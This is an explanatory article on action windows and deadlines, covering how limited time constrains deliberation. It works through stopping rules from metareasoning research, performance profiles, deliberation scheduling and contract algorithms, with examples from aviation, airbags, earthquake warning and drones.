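# Action windows and deadlines: how the time before an action limits useful thinking

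## What is an action window, and how much of it can go to thinking?

Many actions are worth taking only within a certain time, and working out whether to take them uses some of that time. This problem arises for pilots, airbags, railways and governments, on scales from milliseconds to years. In one case from aviation, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of birds on 15 January 2009 and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from LaGuardia Airport, and all 155 people aboard got out, according to the accident report by the US transport-safety investigators (NTSB, 2010).

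The aircraft that ditched in the Hudson River could only just have made it back to LaGuardia, according to documents that investigators released a year later. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported that the aircraft would have had to turn back at once, leaving the captain little or no time to assess the situation. According to the same documents, the river was the better choice. Any second spent diagnosing the engines reduced the time left to turn back while the runway was still within gliding reach.

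An *action window* runs from the moment an agent could first learn that a choice is due to the last moment when acting still works, called the *deadline*. The action has to take effect before the deadline, so a decision made just before it can still be too late. For example, an airbag that starts to fill as the driver's head reaches the wheel is too late to cushion it.

A deadline is *hard* if lateness makes the action worthless. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nearly hard deadline in tests that added delay to a neural network driving a car. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed between 92% and 100% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions jumped, and at 200 milliseconds the completion rate fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the configuration. A deadline is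 *soft* if the value of the action declines with delay. Braking a train ahead of an earthquake has a soft deadline, because a train that brakes late is moving faster when the shaking comes, but braking late is still better than not braking.

With an *uncertain* deadline, the agent knows only the probability that the window will close at any given time. Sandberg (2019) uses secrets as an example in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics, risks and ethics of ever faster computing. A secret can leak at any time, and Sandberg notes that its keeper can at best estimate a half-life and plan around that.

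The last term is the *fallback action*, which is what happens if no decision arrives in time. For example, the train continues at full speed, or the airbag stays folded. Thinking is needed because the fallback is sometimes the right outcome. An airbag controller that fired at every bump would never be late, but it would kill people. Mueller's *Airbags*, an explainer from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites an official estimate that inflating front airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008.

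### The time budget

Thinking gets whatever the other stages leave over:

window = sensing + thinking + sending the command + carrying it out

*Usable thinking time* is therefore the window minus the time taken by sensing, sending and carrying out the action. If the window is 1 second and those three stages take 0.6 seconds in total, 0.4 seconds are left for thinking. The table below shows how a few changes affect that 0.4 seconds. Its last column gives the number of processing steps that fit, relative to the starting case.

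| Change | Window | Fixed overhead | Thinking time | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 1× |
| Window 20% shorter | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 0.5× |
| Window 40% shorter | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0 s | 0 |
| Processor twice as fast | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 2× |
| Processor twice as fast, window 20% shorter | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 1× |
| Overhead halved | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.75× |

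Because the overhead is fixed, every loss falls on the thinking. A 1% cut in this window removes 2.5% of the thinking time (1 divided by 0.4), and the multiplier grows without limit as the overhead approaches the whole window. A faster processor changes only what fits into the 0.4 seconds. It doubles the number of steps there, and it does nothing at all once the window has shrunk to 0.6 seconds. Halving the overhead does almost as much good as doubling the processor speed, and it goes on helping in the short window where the processor can't. (How many of the available steps are worth taking is a separate matter, since extra thought can stop paying well before the deadline.)

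The sum assumes that each stage waits for the one before. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022), which models how fast a drone can safely fly, allows for overlap, so the total lies between the longest single stage and the sum of all the stages. A drone can make more decisions per second by processing one camera frame while it captures the next, but this doesn't shorten the time between capturing a given frame and adjusting the rotors in response. The plain sum is therefore the safer figure for a single alarm.

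Earthquake warning is one field with explicit time budgets. An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower, stronger S-waves, and an electronic alert travels faster than both. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who needs 3 seconds to take protective action and a system that needs 2 seconds to detect the waves, analyse them and distribute the alert. A warning helps this user only if the physics allows at least 5 seconds. The time a user can spend thinking is the warning's "timeliness", which Minson's seminar summary, *The Theoretical and Observational Limits of Earthquake Early Warning*, defines as the time between receipt of the warning and the arrival of the shaking, minus the time users need for their precautions.

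### What opens a window and what closes it

An action window opens when the agent could first know of the danger, so better detection can lengthen it even if the danger stays the same. According to Sandberg, an airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of first contact in a frontal crash. Side airbags have less time because there is so little space between the occupant and the door. Mueller says they typically deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. With radar, the window can open before the crash. *The Computation of Airbag Deployment Times with the Help of Precrash Information* (2002) describes sensors that measure the closing speed and the time to impact while the cars are still apart.

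Japan's railways gained time in a similar way, by putting seismographs where the waves arrive first. The railway company JR East says instruments on the coast detected the great earthquake of March 2011 before its effects reached the land, and it also hopes to use seismographs on the ocean floor. The emergency brakes on the Shinkansen high-speed trains came on about 10 seconds before the tremors arrived, and trains running at about 270 km/h had slowed to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking, according to the Government of Japan (2013). The system itself needs only about two seconds of the available time to activate, according to the Government of Japan's *We Are Tomodachi Disaster Prevention Edition 2015* (2015).

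An action window can close before the warning arrives. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through a warning algorithm from the US system and added realistic delays for delivery to people's phones. The warning time is the arrival time of the S-wave, minus the time at which the system issues the alert, minus the delivery delay. In the replay, the system issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the magnitude 7.8 shock began. For the magnitude 7.5 shock some nine hours later, it took 10.4 seconds because there were fewer stations near the source. Some places with strong shaking would have had up to 20 seconds of warning if the system alerted people at a low threshold. In a zone around the epicentre, the alert would have arrived after the S-wave,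 so thinking faster would not have helped people there.

In all of these cases physics closes the window, but other agents can close it too. Sandberg gives the example of an empire with a rebellious province. If the army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to dig in, the capital has lost, however wise its orders. A missile attack involves both an adversary, who chooses when to launch, and physics, which sets the flight time. Sandberg puts that time at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just about enough for a call between the two leaderships, and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

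Rules can also close a window, as when an organisation's budget period ends. These deadlines are unusual in that people can move them. For example, a stock exchange that delays all trades gives slower traders more time to act. Finally, an opportunity may lose value as time passes. A disease grows more dangerous while doctors deliberate, and a weather forecast that takes years to compute is useless by the time it is ready.

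### Timeliness, timing and time budgets

Sandberg distinguishes three reasons speed can be valuable. One is *timeliness*, which means that one thing happens before another, such as the brakes engaging before the shaking starts. Timeliness usually has a threshold, beyond which more speed adds little. Route planning for drivers became fast enough once computers could do it within about a minute, as they could in the 1990s. By the early 1970s, dedicated electronics could decide in time whether to deploy an airbag. Faster chips have since mostly made that decision more sophisticated, though Sandberg allows that better sensors may have mattered more.

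*Timing* means making something happen at a chosen moment. For example, one of the first steps in bomb disposal is to shake the device. If it has a vibration detector, it may explode, but at a moment the expert has chosen and prepared for. The action window here has a start as well as an end, so an agent that finishes thinking early has to wait before acting. Speed still helps because it lets the agent choose the moment.

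A *time budget* is the span within which an agent has to fit everything it cares about. It could be a human life, the life of a company, or the period until the situation has changed too much. Many decisions share the same budget, so an hour spent on one is unavailable for the others, even when none of them has a deadline soon.

A change can affect one of the three without affecting another. If a system already meets its deadline comfortably, a processor upgrade won't improve its timeliness, but it may still save much of a time budget over thousands of repetitions.

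### Three limits that look alike

An agent may fail to act well in time because it thought too slowly. It may also have lacked the information it needed to decide, or the time to carry out its decision, and a faster processor would fix neither problem.

The drone model of Krishnan and colleagues makes the difference visible. Suppose a drone can see obstacles at a distance *d*, takes a time *T* to sense and respond, and can brake at a rate *a*. Flying at speed *v*, it covers a distance *vT* before the braking starts and *v*²/2*a* while it brakes. It stops short of the obstacle only if the two together come to no more than *d*, and solving for the speed gives

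$$v_\text{safe} = a\left(\sqrt{T^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - T\right)$$

With the paper's sample values of 10 metres of sight and braking at 50 m/s², a drone that responds once a second can safely fly at about 9 m/s. At ten responses a second it can fly at 27 m/s, and at a hundred, 31 m/s. No response rate raises the safe speed above 32 m/s, because at that speed braking alone takes up the whole 10 metres. The researchers tested the model on four of their own drones, which had to stop in front of an obstacle 3 metres away, and the predicted safe speeds were off by 5 to 10%.

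So a drone on the steep part of this curve benefits from a faster computer if the computer is the bottleneck. If the camera delivers frames more slowly than the computer can process them, only a faster camera helps. On the flat part neither helps, and the designers need stronger rotors or less weight. A faster computer can even lower the safe speed, as it did in the model's results for a small commercial drone, where one processor handled 230 frames a second and the other 150. The faster processor weighed about 440 grams with its heatsink, against 47 for the slower one, and the extra weight reduced acceleration enough to outweigh the benefit of quicker decisions.

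Formulas like this one also show that the agent's actions partly determine how long the window is. A drone that slows down has more time before it reaches the obstacle.

Money can fix a slow camera, but it can't remove the more severe information limit that earthquake warnings face. Minson and colleagues imagined a warning system that has no delays and always knows exactly how large an earthquake has grown so far, then simulated a magnitude 8 rupture moving down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. Twenty seconds in, the system still forecast light shaking for the city, because the rupture had only reached magnitude 7 and was still far away. It could not justify a warning of very strong shaking until about 67 seconds in, which left residents about 8 seconds. Residents willing to act on a forecast of light shaking would have had 48 seconds, but also many false alarms.

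*Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* compared the first 3 to 5 seconds of large earthquakes and found that those above magnitude 7.5 looked alike, which it attributed to the way such earthquakes grow. Better instruments or faster computers would not have determined the earthquake's size sooner, because it had to develop further first.

How quickly a body can carry out an action depends mostly on its size. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems grows in proportion to their length, so a larger body uses up more of the window before its action takes effect. Each movable part of a body also has a natural period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, and the shortest of these periods sets how fast the body's controller needs to be. The small movable parts of the human body have periods of a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are of the same order. Reacting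 much faster would sometimes help, but not often enough to justify a faster brain.

In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated human brains running on computers, Hanson (2016) argues that a faster mind suits a proportionally smaller body. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control. This proportion holds when the body's stiffness sets its period of motion. The period of a leg swinging freely under gravity is instead proportional to the square root of its length, so a leg one thousandth as long would swing only about 32 times as fast.

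## When should an agent stop thinking and act?

The time budget sets an upper limit on thinking, but an agent doesn't have to use all of it. A doctor who has 20 minutes before a treatment stops working may do better to start it after 5, because the patient is getting worse and other patients are waiting. An agent therefore has to decide when to stop thinking, even when it knows the deadline exactly.

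Classical decision theory leaves out the decision of when to stop thinking and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the theory's ideal agent, "economic man", as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which is best. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon began to study rationality in agents of limited ability, a subject now called *bounded rationality*. In Simon's model, people and animals *satisfice*, meaning they take a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

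An agent has what the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality if it maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, according to a survey by Schut and Wooldridge (2002), *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*. An answer is then good enough once the deliberation needed to improve it would lose more utility than the improvement would add. In 1968 Good proposed using this idea to decide which lines of play a chess program should examine. J. E. Matheson published a similar idea the same year, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) note in *Selecting Computations*, which treats the choice of what to think about as a formal decision problem.

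### What one more step of thought is worth

A stopping rule needs a measure of what the next step of thinking would achieve. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Select Computations*, define the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent takes the step and continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the thinking. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the formula is short:

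$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - c$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of action *i*, $\mu_i'$ is its estimate after the step, and *c* is the value the agent loses by spending time on the step. The two maxima are the value of the action that looks best after the step and the value of the action that looks best now.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used one-step values to choose which moves an Othello program should examine. Under their general stopping rule, as Schut and Wooldridge describe it, the agent keeps taking the thinking step with the highest expected net value until no step has a positive value. It then carries out the action that currently looks best.

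A thinking step that can't change the action has no value under this rule, however much the agent would learn from it. Suppose one action will keep the highest estimated value whatever the step reveals. That estimate may rise or fall, but its expected change is zero, because otherwise the agent should already have revised it. The two maxima then cancel, leaving only the cost.

Hay and colleagues give a numerical example with three options. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option C has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what A, B or both are worth, but each value it learns reduces its payoff by 0.2.

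Suppose C is worth 0. B looks best, with an average of 1. Investigating B can't by itself change the choice, because even if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, that beats the 0 the agent expects from A or C. Investigating A could change the choice, because half the time A turns out to be worth 1.5, and switching to it gains 0.5. The average gain is therefore 0.25, which makes the investigation worthwhile.

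Now suppose C is worth 1. A bad result for B would send the agent to C, which is 0.75 better, so investigating B gains 0.375 on average. Investigating A still gains 0.25. The agent should now start with B, even though A and B haven't changed, because the value of investigating an option depends on the alternatives.

The cost *c* includes whatever the agent loses by acting later. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of a chief executive who can carry out a default policy today or first run a simulation that takes a week. The value of the simulation is the value of the resulting policy a week from now, minus the value of the default policy today. If the simulation only confirms the default, the company carries out the same policy a week later than it could have.

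### A worked example

Suppose the quality of a decision after *t* seconds of thought is

$$q(t) = 1 - e^{-t/10}$$

where 0 is the value of the fallback action and 1 is the value of a perfect decision. A curve like this, which gives the expected quality of a decision as a function of the time spent on it, is a *performance profile*. This one rises quickly and then flattens.

If the agent has 20 seconds of usable thinking time and delay carries no penalty before the deadline, it should use all 20 seconds, reaching a quality of 0.865. An agent that thinks twice as fast can do as much in that window as the first would in 40 seconds, reaching 0.982.

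Now let each second of delay cost 0.02. The agent should continue for as long as quality rises by more than 0.02 per second. The slope of the curve is $0.1e^{-t/10}$, which falls to 0.02 at

$$t^* = 10 \ln 5 \approx 16.1 \text{ seconds}$$

By then, quality has reached 0.80 and the delay penalty is 0.32, so the net value is 0.48. Thinking for the full 20 seconds would give 0.46. The 20-second deadline doesn't *bind*, meaning that the agent would stop at the same time without it.

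A 10-second deadline does bind. It stops the agent at a quality of 0.63 and a net value of 0.43. Quality is still rising by 0.037 per second at that point, so extra time would be worth about 0.017 per second after subtracting the cost of delay. (A whole extra second would gain slightly less, 0.015, because the curve flattens along the way.)

The window sets an upper limit on thinking, but the best stopping time is often earlier. The agent should think for 16.1 seconds or until the window's limit, whichever comes first. Extending the window therefore helps when it goes from 10 seconds to 16, but not from 20 to 30.

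*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives the general solution. For a profile $1 - e^{-kt}$ and a loss of $c$ per second of delay, the best stopping time is $\ln(k/c)/k$. The paper calculates this time for $c = 0.04$ and $c = 0.08$, using the same curve as this example. The table adds other values of $c$ and assumes there is no deadline.

| Cost of delay per second | Best stopping time | Quality | Net value |
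|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.0 s | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 s | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 9.2 s | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 s | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

Each doubling of the time penalty shortens the best stopping time by about 6.9 seconds, which is a larger fraction of a shorter stopping time. Doubling the penalty from 0.04 to 0.08 removes three quarters of the thinking time and nearly all of the net value. At 0.10, the penalty equals the steepest slope of the curve, so the agent should take the fallback action at once.

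A faster mind should usually stop sooner. When each second of delay lowers the value by 0.02, the mind that is twice as fast should stop after 11.5 seconds instead of 16.1. It still gets more thinking done (23 seconds' worth at the slower speed), and its net value is 0.67 instead of 0.48. Very slow minds should stop early too, because their thinking adds barely more value than the delay removes. At this rate of loss, no mind with a profile of this form should think for longer than 18.4 seconds, whatever its speed, so a 20-second deadline would not affect any of them.

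Delay can reduce an answer's value proportionally instead of by a fixed amount per second. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, multiplied the value of an answer by a factor that shrinks with time. If the answer in the example loses value at a rate of 2% per second, the best stopping time is 10 ln 6, or 17.9 seconds. At 10% per second it is still 6.9 seconds, whereas with a fixed loss of 0.10 per second the agent shouldn't think at all. The results differ because the agent starts with no answer better than the fallback, so a proportional loss initially takes nothing away.

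Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the expected number of thinking steps can't exceed the expected gain from perfect information divided by the value lost per step. This limit holds whatever the shape of the curve. In the example, a perfect decision is worth 1 and each second of thinking subtracts 0.02, so an agent following the best policy will think for at most 50 seconds on average.

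An agent can spend more time thinking than a particular decision was worth, even if each step was the right one to take. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent runs simulations to find out which. After equal numbers of successes and failures, it knows no more than it did at the start. It can't recover the time it has spent, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, however many times this happens.

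### Profiles with other shapes

For the curve above, the agent can stop as soon as another moment of thinking would lose more than it gains, because the curve only gets flatter. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, proved that this rule is optimal if the value of the answer rises at a rate that never increases and the loss from delay rises at a rate that never decreases. Otherwise, the agent may have to compare several stopping times.

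Many calculations produce nothing until they finish, so their profile rises in a single step. Suppose one takes 15 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.8. If each second of delay subtracts 0.02, the net value is 0.5, and the agent should start the calculation only if the window allows at least 15 seconds. The simple stopping rule fails here because the first second lowers the net value without improving the answer, so an agent that looked only one second ahead would never start.

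Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, argue that procedures of this kind do well if the available time hardly varies and the designers have tuned the procedure to it. If the available time varies a lot, procedures that improve their answer gradually do better. Dean and Boddy called these "anytime algorithms". (The term usually refers to interruptible algorithms, which return their best answer so far whenever the agent stops them, unlike contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance.)

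The value of a search for a single solution, such as the combination of a safe, also stays at zero until the search succeeds, but the agent doesn't know when that will be. If the chance of success is constant at about 10% per second, the probability of having found the solution after *t* seconds is $1 - e^{-t/10}$, the same curve as in the worked example. But the agent should continue until it succeeds or the window closes, rather than stop at 16.1 seconds. While it is still searching, its chance of success in the next second is the same as it was in the first, worth 0.1 per second against a delay cost of 0.02. With a 20-second limit, its expected net value is 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an agent that always waits until 16.1 seconds to act. A longer window always helps, because the deadline cuts off any search that hasn't succeeded.

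The stopping time changes again if the agent doubts that a solution exists. If it starts with even odds that there is none, each second without success makes it more pessimistic, and it should give up after 10 ln 4, or about 13.9, seconds.

The average curve is therefore not enough if the agent can see how its own thinking is going. Zilberstein distinguishes schedules that the agent fixes before it starts from schedules that it adjusts as it thinks. A fixed schedule is optimal if the agent can predict both how its answer will improve and what a given answer will be worth at any later time. Otherwise, the agent can gain from checking its progress.

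Curves that flatten more slowly make the best stopping time less sensitive to urgency. Horvitz and Breese also analysed profiles of the form $1 - 1/(kt^a)$. If *a* is 1, the best stopping time is $1/\sqrt{kc}$, so quadrupling the delay penalty *c* halves it. With the exponential curve, the same increase, from 0.02 to 0.08, cuts the stopping time from 16.1 seconds to 2.2.

Designers usually estimate a profile from statistics on earlier runs. Zilberstein measured a simulated robot's route planner, which first finds a rough path and then refines it section by section. It needed about 30% of a standard search's time to produce routes about 10% longer than the shortest one.

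The profile also affects which reasoning method an agent should choose. Horvitz describes an automated system in an intensive-care unit that has to estimate the probability of a condition before it gives a costly treatment. One method runs random simulations, and its estimate eventually becomes precise. Another uses a simplified model, which gives a rough answer sooner but improves more slowly. A stored rule is available almost at once and never improves. Horvitz drew the curves for these methods to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them.

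The following numbers fit the same pattern. The thorough method has the profile from the worked example, the quick method's quality at time $t$ is $0.6(1 - e^{-t/2})$, and the stored rule gives a quality of 0.3 immediately. The table gives the net value of each method if the agent uses it alone and stops at the best time.

| Cost of delay per second | Thorough method | Quick method | Stored rule |
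|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

As delay becomes more harmful, the agent should switch from the thorough method to the quick one and then to the stored rule. In Horvitz's example, the patient first shows signs of poor oxygenation, which favours the simplified model. If blood pressure then falls sharply, the stored rule may be best.

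### Several decisions on one processor

An agent often has to make several decisions in the same period. Dean and Boddy imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it appears and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but several objects may be in view at once.

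Deciding how to divide the time is called *deliberation scheduling*. Dean and Boddy's method for profiles with diminishing returns works backwards from the last deadline. It gives each slice of time to the decision whose quality would rise fastest, among those whose deadlines are still ahead at that point.

Suppose an agent faces two equally important decisions, each with the profile from the worked example. Decision A is due after 10 seconds and decision B after 12, and delay does no other harm. The last 2 seconds can only go to B, because A's deadline has passed. The method gives each part of the first 10 seconds to whichever decision has been allocated less so far, since its curve is steeper. Each decision gets 6 seconds and reaches a quality of 0.45. The agent can think about A for the first 6 seconds and B for the next 6.

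Always working on the most urgent decision until its deadline would give A 10 seconds and B only 2, for a total quality of 0.81 instead of 0.90. The agent should switch from A to B after 6 seconds, well before A's deadline, because more thinking then improves B more than A.

Delay can cause a loss even if nothing in the outside world gets worse, because time spent on A is time taken from B. When the agent switches to B, another second of thinking about either decision would gain about 0.055. If A were the only decision and each second of delay lost 0.055, the stopping rule would give the same 6 seconds.

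Boddy and Dean later proved that a version of their method is optimal, according to Schut and Wooldridge. The proof assumes that the value of each response is independent of the others, so the total value is their sum. Dean and Boddy's original analysis also assumes that switching between decisions takes no time or other resources and that reactions take negligible time. They warn that without this last assumption the problem can become arbitrarily complex, because a better reaction may take longer to carry out, leaving less time to find it.

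Dividing time equally can fail for decisions with step profiles, where a calculation has no value until it finishes. If two calculations each take 7 seconds and both are due in 10 seconds, an equal split finishes neither. The agent has time for only one, so it has to choose which to complete.

Sometimes the competing tasks are stages of the same decision, such as diagnosing a fault and then planning the repair. Zilberstein considered two stages with profiles $1 - e^{-\lambda_1 t}$ and $1 - e^{-\lambda_2 t}$, where the quality of the result is the sum of the two. If the total time is *t*, the first stage should get

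$$t_1 = \frac{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_2) + \lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

If an agent has 20 seconds to split between a diagnosis that improves at a rate of 0.1 and a repair plan that improves at a rate of 0.2, it should spend 11 seconds on the diagnosis and 9 on the plan. The diagnosis gets more time because the plan improves faster and soon has little left to gain. With less than about 3.5 seconds in total, the agent should spend all of its time on the plan.

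A player in a timed game faces a similar trade-off between moves. Hay and colleagues modified a program that plays Go by simulating many games from the current position. Their version stopped when another simulation no longer seemed worth the time, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with a nominal 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary version. It also used a different method to choose which moves to simulate, so stopping early explains only part of the advantage. The benefit was largest with an intermediate number of simulations per move. With too few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

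### Deciding how long to think also takes time

All these rules require some calculation, which also takes time. An agent that wants to account for all of its time should therefore decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the *regress problem*, in which including an agent's limits in a model of rational choice creates an endless series of decisions about how to decide. The calculation can also be hard in practice. Zilberstein proved that finding the best division of time among the parts of a program is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

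Thorstad discusses two philosophical replies. One lowers the standards of rationality for bounded agents. The other bases an action's rationality on the deliberation that produced it, so a poor action can still be rational if the agent deliberated well. Computer scientists have mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for the higher-level decision.

#### Looking one step ahead

The least computationally demanding way to estimate the value of computation is to assume that the next step of thinking will be the last. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used this shortcut. It soundly beat a program that scored positions the same way but used a standard search method, even though it examined significantly fewer positions. Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption does not generally hold.

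Looking only one step ahead fails when one step of thinking can't change the agent's choice but several could. Suppose an agent can choose between an option worth 0.7 and one that succeeds with an unknown probability, and it initially considers all probabilities equally likely. One successful simulation raises its estimate for the uncertain option from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. The agent therefore sees no benefit in running a simulation and stops thinking.

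A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the agent would switch. The probability of two successes in a row is 1/3, and switching gains 0.05, so the expected gain is about 0.017. The agent needs the second simulation only if the first one succeeds, so it runs 1.5 simulations on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each simulation reduces the gain by less than about 0.011.

Hay and colleagues proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop too early but won't continue when it should stop, because whenever this shortcut favours another computation, the optimal policy does too. As a remedy, they proposed considering any number of further steps, as long as they all concern the same option. In tests with 25 options, this did significantly better than the one-step rule and the other methods they compared. The one-step rule did poorly because it soon reached a point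 where no single computation could change the choice.

A short window makes the error less harmful. If there is only time for one more step, treating it as the last is correct.

#### Rules worked out in advance

An agent can also do most of the calculation before the window opens. The stored rule in Horvitz's intensive-care example works this way, and so does a pilot's emergency checklist. Most programs that search for a route while moving have a built-in policy for when to act. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes one well-known method that always commits to a single action and others that always commit to the entire path found so far. The paper explores whether a program can do better by deciding when to commit as it goes.

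The prepared rule can be a rule about how to think. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn in advance how to choose computations. They tested it on deciding when to stop thinking, dividing thinking between options, and planning. Its choices were close to optimal on all three. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after they counted the time it spent choosing computations.

Rules of this kind move the cost to a time when delay is cheap, but someone has to foresee the situation.

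#### Dividing time between control and execution

Horvitz and Breese divided the total time into three parts:

total time = execution + planning how to think + working out this division

Execution is thinking about the problem itself. Planning how to think can make execution faster, for example by finding a simpler formulation of the problem. The last part ends the regress because it only applies a formula, which takes a short, constant time, set at 0.01 seconds in the example.

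Suppose the agent from the worked example wants to reach a quality of 0.865, which takes 20 seconds without planning. Its rate of improvement *k* starts at 0.1, and each second of planning adds 0.05 to it. Horvitz and Breese's condition for the shortest total time then gives 4.3 seconds of planning and 6.3 seconds of execution, or 10.6 seconds in all. Planning saves time because it makes execution more than three times as fast. If each second of planning added less than 0.005 to the rate, the agent should start executing at once.

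The formula takes little computation only because the agent already knows how quickly its thinking improves, how much planning helps and how much harm delay does. It has to learn these values from earlier problems or get them from a designer, and if the values are wrong, it will stop thinking at the wrong time. Horvitz accepted that the regress can't be completely avoided, and wrote that limits on this higher-level effort would have to come from experience or rules of thumb.

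## What if the agent does not know when the window will close?

The stopping rules above are easiest to apply when the agent knows its deadline. A scientist deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it first does not know the deadline, because a rival could publish the same result any day. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives this as an example of a deadline that arrives without warning. It contrasts such deadlines with those announced by a signal, where an agent that responds at once still acts in time. The difference strongly affects how long the agent should think and how well it can expect to do.

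### The worked example with a random deadline

Suppose the quality of the decision after *t* seconds is again $1 - e^{-t/10}$ and delay does no harm while the window is open. The window now has a constant risk of closing, 0.05 per second. The probability that it is still open after *t* seconds is $e^{-0.05t}$, and it lasts 20 seconds on average.

If the agent gets no warning and a late action is worth nothing, the expected value of acting at time *t* is

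$$V(t) = e^{-0.05t}\left(1 - e^{-0.1t}\right)$$

This is highest where its slope is zero:

$$0.15e^{-0.15t} = 0.05e^{-0.05t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^* = 10 \ln 3 \approx 11.0 \text{ seconds}$$

By then quality has reached 2/3, and the window is still open with probability 0.577, so the expected value is 0.385. The risk of the window closing affects this agent in the same way as if its answer lost 5% of its value per second.

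Now suppose that a machine automatically carries out the agent's best answer so far at the moment the window closes. The agent has no reason to stop early, and its expected value is the average quality over all the possible closing times:

$$\int_0^\infty 0.05e^{-0.05t}\left(1 - e^{-0.1t}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx 0.667$$

The gap between the two results is 0.282. About 0.153 of it comes from windows that close within 11 seconds, where the agent without a warning gets nothing even though it already had a usable answer. The other 0.128 comes from windows that stay open longer, where that agent has already acted and can't use the extra time.

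An agent that knew each closing time in advance would also expect 0.667, since it would think until the last moment. Keeping an answer ready therefore works as well here as knowing the deadline. A window of exactly 20 seconds would give 0.865, so randomness still does some harm. The curve flattens, so the agent loses more in short windows than it gains in long ones.

| Average window | When to act without warning | Expected value without warning | Expected value with automatic action |
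|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4.1 s | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10 s | 6.9 s | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | 11.0 s | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 40 s | 16.1 s | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 80 s | 22.0 s | 0.68 | 0.89 |

### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Automatic action helps only if there is an answer to carry out, and a contract algorithm may not have one until it finishes. But contract algorithms are often easier to write and maintain (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020, *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*), so programmers may want to convert one into an interruptible algorithm.

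Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published a general way to handle an unknown deadline in 1991. The agent runs the contract algorithm with an allowance of 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When the window closes, it uses the answer from the last run that finished.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Suppose the last finished run took $2^n$ seconds and the next, of $2^{n+1}$ seconds, is about to end. The total time so far is

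$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n+1} = 2^{n+2} - 1$$

which is just under four times $2^n$. So once the first run has finished, the agent always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the time that has passed. For example, if the window closes after 30 seconds, the agent has finished an 8-second run and lost 15 seconds of work on a 16-second one. On a processor four times as fast, it would do at least as well as a contract algorithm that knew the deadline.

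Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is *a* times as long as the last, the worst-case factor is $a^2/(a-1)$, according to Angelopoulos and Kamali. The factor is 4 when *a* is 2, and 4.5 when *a* is 1.5 or 3. Slow growth wastes time on many short runs, and fast growth leaves long gaps between finished runs. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that only doubling schedules achieve a factor of 4.

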